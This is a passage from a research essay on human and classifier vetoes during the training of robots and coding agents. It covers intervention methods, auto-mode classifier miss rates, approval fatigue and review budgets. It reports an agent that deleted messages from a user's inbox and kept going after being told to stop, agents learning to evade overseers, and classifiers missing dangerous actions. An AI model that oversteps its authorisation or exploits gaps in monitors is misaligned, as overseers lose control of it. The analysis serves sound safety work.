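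Deleting vetoed attempts can even teach the agent to attract vetoes. Suppose a safe method succeeds 60% of the time, while a risky one is vetoed half of the time and otherwise succeeds 90% of the time. If vetoed attempts count as failures, the risky method scores 0.45 on average and the safe one 0.6, so training favours the safe method. If the developer deletes the vetoed attempts while the baseline is 0.6, the risky method in effect scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, so training favours the risky method. As the agent uses it more, the baseline rises towards 0.9 and the safe method falls below it. With deletion, which method wins depends on how often each succeeds when the reviewer allows it, regardless of how often she vetoes it.

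*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* describes the same bias in a small decision process. After a certain action, the agent sometimes enters a state where a person interrupts it. Deleting those episodes leaves only the ones that went well, so the agent overestimates the action's value, chooses it more often and is interrupted more often. The bias remains even if the person occasionally fails to interrupt and the agent therefore still visits every state infinitely often.

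To discourage the vetoed action, the developer has to keep the rollout and score it below the baseline, which also gives the agent more reason to avoid the reviewer. The developer can instead let the agent continue after a denial and score the result, so that a safe recovery gets as much reward as a rollout with no veto. But then, as with Oh and colleagues' filter, the agent has little reason to stop proposing dangerous actions.

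## Human intervention in real robot training

In robotics, people regularly intervene while a reinforcement learning agent trains, and researchers usually report how much of the time a person was in control. Most of these interventions are takeovers, in which a person steers the robot for a while and then hands back control. People often take over to help the robot finish a task, so these interventions provide more evidence about how an agent can learn from interventions than about how reliably a person can stop a catastrophe.

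### A training session with HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present HIL-SERL, a system on which many later methods build. It trains a robot arm on a real task, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard. A session goes as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These train a classifier that gives the robot a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. It is generally right more than 95% of the time.
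2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while she watches. She takes over with a SpaceMouse, a joystick that moves and twists in every direction, when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. The learning software draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and her corrections, and half from a record of the practice runs, which also includes her corrections.

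At first, the operator takes over often and for long stretches. Later, short corrections are enough, and the share of steps under operator control eventually falls to zero. *EXPO-FT* (2026) describes the same decline for a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly completing the task for the robot early in training, because this makes the robot overestimate the value of its own actions.

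Training 12 skills took about 24 hours in total, and each finished policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. The table compares five of these policies with policies that only imitated a person.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
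| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Human corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard, though it still learned to flip an object in a pan every time. Luo and colleagues used no live corrections for the Jenga task because they considered them impractical there. Human help therefore matters least in motions too fast for a person to stop in time.

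In tasks involving contact, a low-level controller added to the operator's protection against damage by limiting the robot's commands, so that the robot could explore safely with random actions. The motherboard still worked after the robot had assembled it. But 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, which is low for a factory task but would be far too high if failures were catastrophic.

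### What the robot learns from a takeover

The simplest way to use a takeover is to have the robot copy it. HG-DAgger, the imitation method in most of Luo and colleagues' comparisons, does this, so its results depend on how well the person performs the task. In their experiments, robots trained this way did not consistently need less help over time. HIL-SERL instead evaluates the person's actions by whether they lead to reward, so the robot can improve on them. On average, robots trained with HIL-SERL finished a task in 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for those trained by imitation.

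Rewarding success can instead reinforce mistakes that the operator corrected. If a robot grips an egg badly and the operator takes over, corrects the grip and puts the egg in its holder, the run counts as a success, and the robot may give its bad grip some of the credit. In principle, HIL-SERL limits this error by valuing each state by what the robot's own policy would do there, as virtual Sarsa does. But when a neural network learns that the operator's actions lead to success, it also raises its estimates for similar actions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *GAINS* that robots often return to bad states even after repeated corrections, which they attribute to such overestimates.

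*TORL-VLA* (2026) addresses the problem with an "intervention-censored critic", a second value estimate that ignores any success after a takeover. The robot acts in half-second chunks of ten actions. For a chunk that doesn't end the run, the critic's target is

y = R − c·m + (1 − m) γ¹⁰ Q_next

R is the reward during the chunk, and Q_next is the estimated value of what follows. The marker m is 1 if the robot mostly controlled this chunk and the person mostly controlled the next one, and 0 otherwise. The penalty c is 1. If the person takes over and succeeds about five seconds later, an ordinary critic with γ = 0.99 could value the robot's last chunk at about 0.37, while the censored target is −1. An ordinary critic runs alongside the censored one, and the robot also imitates the person's corrections.

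The robot had to put a cup in a holder, lock a latch and place an egg without breaking it. It completed the whole sequence in 28 of 30 trials, compared with 23 for a method that had neither the censored critic nor touch data during online training. Without the critic, it completed about 80 of 90 separate subtasks instead of 89. Each version trained on its own data, so some of this difference may be chance variation between runs.

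According to Lin and colleagues, RLIF gives the robot a negative reward when a person starts to take over. The person's corrections can then be clumsy, but she has to step in at the right moment. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot proposed. It stores both actions and trains the robot to move towards the first and away from the second. The correction counts for less if the robot's value estimate is as high for its own action as for the person's. This protects the robot from bad advice, but it also weakens a correction when the person has seen a danger that the estimate doesn't reflect.

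*Q-OIL* takes nearly the opposite approach to RLIF by adding a bonus to the steps the person controls. The bonus encourages the robot to explore where the person has led it and fades as takeovers become rare. A separate critic estimates future value without the bonus, because if the bonus spread to earlier steps, the robot would learn to value the mistakes that lead to takeovers. In a small grid world, an agent without this separation got stuck before reaching its goal.

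| Method | Use of a takeover | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies her actions | She performs the task well |
| HIL-SERL | Learns from her actions and the task reward | Her actions help the robot reach success |
| RLIF | Penalizes the robot when she steps in | Her timing identifies the robot's mistakes |
| TORL-VLA | Gives the robot no credit for success after she steps in | She reliably steps in when the robot is about to fail |
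| OHP-RL | Ranks her action above the robot's | She improves on the robot's proposal, though not always |
| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus to the steps she controls | She leads the robot in a useful direction |
| GAINS | Penalizes the step before she takes over and models the spread of outcomes | Her timing is informative but inconsistent |

### How good the interventions are

The eight participants in *Q-OIL* all had experience of steering robots, but their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The robot needed about three times as many steps to reach its goal after an average correcting action as after the best possible action, and about twice as many after an average action in a demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from its goal than before.

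These figures measure progress on the task, not safety. A person who backs the robot away from a fragile object slows the task, so the study would score her action as bad. The figures are therefore a reason not to copy corrections blindly, but they do not show that people are bad at preventing harm.

Variation in the timing of interventions is more worrying for a veto. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks, and two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At the 20 actions per second of the *TORL-VLA* robot, 3.3 seconds is 66 actions, so a penalty on the last action before a takeover could easily fall on a harmless action.

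GAINS predicts a range of outcomes for each action instead of a single average. The robot picks the candidate action whose worst outcomes are least bad, which steers it away from actions that sometimes lead to a human takeover. This makes learning more robust to late interventions, but it can't undo harm that happens before the person reacts. GAINS had a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's.

### Automating the person who intervenes

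Several 2026 systems replace most takeovers with automatic ones. UniIntervene, by Deng and colleagues, steps in when the robot stops making progress. It estimates how close the robot is to success, V, on a scale that approaches 1 near completion, and computes a risk score

R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ_rⁱ (ε − ΔV_{t−i})

The sum covers recent steps, ΔV is the actual progress at each step, ε is the expected progress, and γ_r gives older steps less weight. When the score is high, the system looks up a similar situation in its memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards the good state that followed. On five real tasks, the system raised the success rate from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control by more than half.

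A high score indicates that a robot has stalled, not that it is dangerous. A robot that makes steady progress while its elbow swings towards somebody's head would get a low score. With the same recent lack of progress, a robot at V = 0.2 gets eight times the score of a robot at V = 0.9.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which bases its interventions on one demonstration. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, the software usually guides it back. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Across six tasks, the robots needed 154 minutes of training in total to reach 50 successes in 50 trials, compared with 237 minutes for HIL-SERL with a human operator. The robots started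 from the same position each time. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single demonstration can't cover very diverse failures.

AutoSERL switches off its help after the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions. In the drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined when the help stayed on, partly because the robot came to rely on the corrections, according to Liu and colleagues.

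At each decision, UniIntervene++ can leave the robot in control, steer it back to a demonstrated path or run a program written for the task. Both kinds of help carry a cost, so the system learns to use them only when they improve the result. Lin and colleagues compared it with the earlier methods on five tasks:

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
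| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

The reduction in human steering depends heavily on how much the operator helps in the comparison runs. For wiping a whiteboard, Deng and colleagues report that a person controlled 31% of steps under HIL-SERL, while Lin and colleagues report 63%. Both papers report 10.9% under UniIntervene, so it reduced human steering on this task by either 64% or 83%, depending on which HIL-SERL figure is used.

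### Whether stalled robots are the main cost

Deng and colleagues argue that most human effort goes into helping robots that are safe but making no progress. Their results support this. When HIL-SERL was combined with a method that predicts and avoids failures, human control fell only from 34% to 25% of steps, a much smaller reduction than UniIntervene achieved. Liu and colleagues found that HIL-SERL needed a person when robots hovered in one place, moved away from the target, ran into obstacles or got stuck. Of these, only the collisions posed an obvious risk of damage.

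The *Q-OIL* participants tended to step in when progress stalled, but this is weaker support than it seems, because their role was to intervene when the robot's behaviour was unsuccessful or too slow, and they were supervising a simulation in which nothing could break. None of these studies reports how many takeovers prevented harm and how many ended a stall.

On tabletop tasks such as folding towels and inserting plugs, people probably spend most of their intervention hours steering the robot rather than preventing harm. Preventing harm may still be a major part of the job, because hours don't measure what would happen if nobody intervened. If one takeover in 500 prevents a serious injury, automating the other 499 would remove nearly all of the steering, but a person would still be needed to prevent the injury.

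### Counting all the human time

The intervention rate counts only the time when a person steers. Suppose a robot trains for two hours. At the rates in Lin and colleagues' comparison, an operator would steer for 65 minutes under HIL-SERL and for 55 seconds under UniIntervene++. But Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety override, and if the operator has to watch throughout to use it, she spends two hours either way. If the demonstrations and the task program for the automatic helper take another hour to prepare, total human time rises to three hours even though the takeovers have almost disappeared.

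Research on vigilance suggests that watching a robot becomes harder when takeovers are rare. Rarer takeovers save operator time only if the operator can safely leave the robot or supervise several at once, as people did with ThriftyDAgger.

Preparation can take far longer than the training itself. *TORL-VLA* reports 121 minutes of online robot practice, excluding time spent resetting the scene. The preparation included recording 539 demonstrations of the full task. If each took 165 seconds, the average length of the trained robot's successful runs, recording them took about 25 hours.

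Training also requires judging whether each attempt succeeded. In *RL Token* (2026), a person labels every episode, and AutoSERL relies on manual reward labels even though its interventions are automatic. A learned model can take over this work. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used one to raise success from about 30% to 90% within 200 episodes, and adding human help improved sample efficiency by a further 50%. But people then have to check the model's labels. Luo and colleagues sometimes had to collect extra examples to correct their reward classifier's mistakes.

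Counting takeovers can also exaggerate the reduction in human effort. In a task where two arms put a bottle into a backpack, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers, 53% fewer than the comparison method's 36. But the share of steps under human control fell by only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%, because its takeovers were longer on average.

### What carries over to irreversible harm

The censored critic is useful well beyond robotics. If an overseer vetoes a dangerous action and the task later succeeds, the agent shouldn't get credit for the vetoed action. The software only needs to record who controlled each step. But the critic also penalizes interruptions, which gives the agent the same reason to evade the overseer as the Atari penalty did.

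Limits built into the robot's controller also carry over, because they don't depend on a person reacting in time. They cover only harms that a designer can express as limits on force, speed or position.

The penalties in these experiments are far too small to deter catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues give the robot 10 points for success and subtract 1 for a step that leads to a takeover. Ignoring delays, a risky method that always triggers one extra takeover still earns more points on average if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable when the robot might drop a spoon. To prevent catastrophes, the Atari researchers set their penalty, where they could, higher than anything the agent could gain from one.

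AutoSERL's rule for ending its help can leave the robot unguarded after a single good episode, so it is unsuitable where harm is irreversible. The unassisted practice in UniIntervene++ is also unsuitable there. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's earlier software does not repair an object it has damaged.

A falling intervention rate, like a falling number of vetoes, is weak evidence of safety. The rate may have fallen because an automatic helper replaced the operator's interventions, or because the operator stopped noticing problems. To rule these out, researchers would have to record the reason for each intervention and review a sample of the runs in which nobody intervened.

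## People and classifiers as approvers of language-model agents' actions

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files and running commands. Before the agent runs a command, the software around it can pause and ask the user to approve or deny the command. A denial vetoes a single action, much like the Atari overseer's block, except that the agent then has to find its own replacement. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

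Nearly all the evidence about these prompts comes from finished agents in everyday use, so it applies to training only by analogy. The commands are similar, and a person who overlooks a dangerous one in everyday use would probably overlook it in training too. But a finished agent's network doesn't change after each denial, so the agent doesn't gradually find the approver's errors as the Road Runner agent did. Approvers would therefore probably miss a larger share of dangerous commands during a long training run than they do in everyday use.

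### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting dangerous commands and counting how many they approve.

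Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were under evaluation but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

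| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on vigilance, although some of the fall may be because testers who approve without reading get through more prompts and so are overrepresented late in sessions. Fatigue within a session can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start.

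### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer guarding her own database would probably catch more. This limitation matters less for training, because a hired overseer would also have no stake in the agent's tasks and so may resemble the testers more than the developer.

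The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier, because a system that compares each command with the user's request can easily recognise a clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers and auto mode would have blocked.

Anthropic's data from real sessions also favor auto mode over manual approval, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

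*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on fatigue from 400 people who reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved. They take the drop in comments as a sign of declining scrutiny, but better code would also need fewer comments.

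People can do much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Most of them were happy to allow one, a phone call to confirm a flight, and they blocked 68% of the other six.

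Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, while a coding agent's prompt may show only a line of code. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had reason to keep expecting it. They also made all their decisions in less than two and a half minutes, too short a time for fatigue to set in.

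A second group in the same study saw only the ten actions that a language model had not cleared, which included all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 actions. Showing people fewer prompts therefore didn't make them more careful here, though it might in a session long enough to tire them.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer of its actions individually. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let it run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the study behind this figure, found that the share rises above 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from checking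 each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Part of this shift may instead come from users who wanted more autonomy from the start but took time to change Claude Code's default, which at the time was to ask about every action. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so more experience doesn't always lead to more interventions. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many interruptions prevented harm. Many may have only put the task back on course, as with robot takeovers.

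An interruption is also a weaker safeguard than a veto, because the command may already have run. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, such as edits to code with a saved history, but it can't replace a veto on an action that does irreversible damage in one step.

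### How the auto mode classifier works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that decides in the user's place. An action passes through up to four stages:

1. An allowlist lets low-risk actions, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review.
2. A language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each remaining action, with instructions to block it if in doubt.
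3. If the quick filter flags the action, the same model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

The model applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, leaking it, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

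The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and it removes the output because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier less accurate. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

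Hiding the explanations from the classifier would be even more useful in training, because the agent could not get a deletion approved by describing it favorably. The agent could still learn to exploit mistakes in how the classifier judges the commands themselves.

### The error rates by stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

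| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only what the quick filter has flagged. It can overturn a block but can't catch anything the filter missed, so it lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous, adding the reasoning stage prevents about 800 false alarms and lets roughly one more dangerous action through.

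This trade-off suits a programmer whose mistakes are mostly reversible. Where one miss could be a catastrophe, 800 needless denials might do much less harm. But with a strict filter, the person also has to step in more often. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, the agent would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any danger that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

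In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who now run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

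Deliberate attacks can expose further errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A developer would need to repeat this search throughout a training run because the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

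### The test with 128 ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches of code. They varied how precisely each request was worded, how many targets it could cover and how much was at stake. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81%.

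Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because 93 of the 253 actions were of kinds that the design exempts from review, so the classifier could not stop them. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The rest comes mainly from differences between the cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were mistakes that arose in its employees' ordinary work. Ji and colleagues designed theirs so that permitted and forbidden targets would be easy to confuse. In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my" stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers. Another version drops the word "my", but under the answer key the agent may still cancel only the user's own jobs. A classifier given only the second version has little basis for flagging the cancellation of a colleague's job.

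Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs should not be applied to everyday use. Their test still shows that a classifier can add little safety when requests are vague. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% when nothing checked its actions.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran the 128 requests on newer versions of three products to find out why automatic approvers missed forbidden actions (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The approvers allowed 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. But for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable models did not reliably help, because the missing information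 was about what the user wanted.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, such as files in the development area that belong to a named user and a named project. They had the approvers judge the recorded actions again, with and without the sentence:

| Product | Missed, original request | False alarms, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, limits stated |
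|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 42% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 29% | 20% | 2% |

False alarms and misses both fell here, although a stricter threshold usually increases false alarms. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence added, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

The sentence also affected whether it helped to show the classifier the output of earlier commands. With vague requests, the output did not reduce misses, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision to leave it out. Once the limits were clear, including the output cut the average miss rate across ten model settings from 9% to 2%, because the classifier could check who owned each target. Developers who include this output would still have to protect the classifier from instructions planted in it.

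These are best-case results because the stated limits were always complete and correct. Yang and colleagues wrote them from the benchmark's answer key and did not test partial or mistaken ones. Even then, stating the limits did not remove every error. In one Codex run, the approver rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and allowed 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects would be small or reversible.

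### What to ask a person to judge

The evidence is against asking a person to approve every step. Reviewers catch few of the dangerous commands, and many users turn the prompts off. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and shows that asking the reviewer more often can make a system less safe.

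An approval prompt has to describe the effect of an action, such as "this will permanently delete 40 customer records", and not just show the command. Asking less often is not enough, because the testers' results were poor even at the start of their sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests showing whether the action can be undone.

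People can judge an agent's plans better than its individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of individual actions, so they evidently read the plans. A plan also shows how steps combine. Deleting either a file or its only backup is harmless while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

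However, the 39% figure is weak evidence about safety. People reject plans because they prefer another design or because the agent misunderstood the task, and the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch. The agent also might not follow an approved plan, so a classifier still has to compare each action with the plan. A plan that names its permitted targets would give the classifier the information it lacked in the ambiguous tests.

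People may find it difficult to state such limits in advance. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw in the prompts. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Asking about the task at hand, such as whether to cancel everyone's jobs or only the user's own, might get a more useful answer than asking for a general rule about deletion.

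People should also continue to approve or reject rare actions with severe or irreversible consequences. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. The reviewer needs time to investigate, and no deadline should depend on her approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that she not benefit from the work she approves. As with any rule for calling a person, she sees only the actions that the software recognises as high-stakes.

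Isolating the agent in a sandbox can remove many of the remaining prompts. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of an 84% reduction in permission prompts.

In training, a developer has an advantage over the users in these studies because she usually chooses the tasks and can write down their limits beforehand. Yang and colleagues needed only eight sentences to cover all 128 requests. Writing eight sentences and checking them carefully is a far better use of a developer's attention than applying the same rules to thousands of commands. However, the rules protect only against the dangers she thought of when she wrote them.

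## Planning vetoes for the training of long-horizon language-model agents

In the Atari experiments, one person watched one agent, and the game paused while she decided. A language-model agent learning to repair software or do office work makes hundreds of attempts at once, each of which can take hundreds of actions. A developer who wants a veto in such a run first has to work out how many actions need judging and how many dangerous ones will still get through.

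### How these agents train

*TVCACHE* (2026), which presents a way to reuse tool-call results, describes the basic training loop. The model attempts a task in several parallel rollouts, each alternating between reasoning and tool calls run in a sandbox. When all the rollouts have ended, the software combines their rewards and updates the model.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 production training runs of coding agents in two weeks of October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. A rollout normally uses at least two sandboxes, because the agent works in one and the software then tests its changes in another. A run therefore contained roughly 13,000 rollouts, and all 122 runs about 1.5 million. In one group of runs, up to 1,728 rollouts were in progress at once.

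Developers usually cap the length of a rollout. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training, allows 300 turns in its coding experiments, with at most one tool call per turn. *Li²SAO* (2026), which tests a training algorithm, also allows 300 turns but stops every rollout after an hour. Most rollouts are much shorter than the longest ones. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, the number of tool calls per rollout has a long tail.

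*Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba's ROME model trained on more than a million recorded attempts, though many were used for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A million rollouts of 50 actions each is therefore a reasonable size to budget for. Amazon ran more than that in two weeks, and 50 actions is a sixth of the usual cap per rollout.

### The hours for a million rollouts

A million rollouts of 50 actions contain 50 million actions. If a person needs 10 seconds to judge each action, judging them all would take about 139,000 hours, or 69 years at 2,000 hours a year. To keep up with Amazon's 1.5 million rollouts, about 2,600 people would have to work full time for the same two weeks.

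Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, so that the million rollouts contain 500 dangerous actions. A reviewer would see one about every 278 hours, or seven working weeks. If reviewers caught 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study, they would miss 432 of the 500.

A classifier can screen all 50 million actions so that a person reviews only the ones it flags. Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 200,000 harmless actions and 415 dangerous ones, and miss 85 dangerous ones. A person who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need about 1,700 hours, less than one working year.

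Only about one flag in 480 would be dangerous, so the reviewer would again be looking for something rare. If she wrongly approved a tenth of the dangerous actions she saw, another 42 would get through. Somebody has to check the flags in everyday use because a false alarm holds up a user's work, but nobody is waiting for the work in training, so the developer can let every denial stand. The classifier would block a harmless action about once in every five rollouts, and the agent could usually find another way to continue. Letting the denials stand saves the 1,700 hours of review and avoids the reviewer's 42 mistakes, although the agent also learns to work around the classifier's false alarms.

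Using the saved hours to check allowed actions at random would achieve little. In 1,700 hours, a person could check about 200,000 of them, with only a 29% chance of seeing at least one of the 85 dangerous ones.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the table changes only part of the budget. The reviewing time is how long it would take a person to check every flag, and the last column counts only the classifier's misses.

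| Assumption | Hours of review | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 1,700 | 85 |
| One run of 13,000 rollouts | 22 | 1 |
| 300 actions per rollout | 10,000 | 510 |
| Five minutes per flag | 16,700 | 85 |
| Quick filter alone (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% misses) | 35,400 | 33 |
| Vague requests (31.9% false alarms, 70.3% misses) | 133,000 | 351 |
| Same requests with stated limits (2% false alarms, 8% misses) | 8,300 | 40 |
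| One action in 1,000 is dangerous | 2,000 | 8,500 |
| One action in 10 million is dangerous | 1,700 | 1 |

The false-alarm rate has the largest effect on the hours of human review. At the error rates Ji and colleagues found for vague requests, checking the flags takes almost as long as judging every action at 10 seconds each, and most dangerous actions still get through.

The number of misses depends most on how often the agent proposes a dangerous action, which is also the figure a developer knows least about. She can estimate the false-alarm rate from a few thousand ordinary actions, but if one action in 100,000 is dangerous, she would need to examine about a million to find ten examples. The danger rate also changes as the agent learns, and the classifier's miss rate can rise, as it did in Road Runner.

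The developer can lower the two figures that matter most, the error rates and the rate of dangerous proposals. She can lower the error rates by stating what each task permits. The ROME team kept about 2,000 of some 60,000 candidate tasks for reinforcement learning. At 10 minutes per task, writing and checking the limits for all 2,000 would take one person 333 hours. With a million rollouts, the agent would attempt each task 500 times, so one set of limits would apply to 25,000 actions. The developer can lower the rate of dangerous proposals by running the agent in a sandbox, where most actions have nothing valuable to damage.

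### Harm spread over many steps

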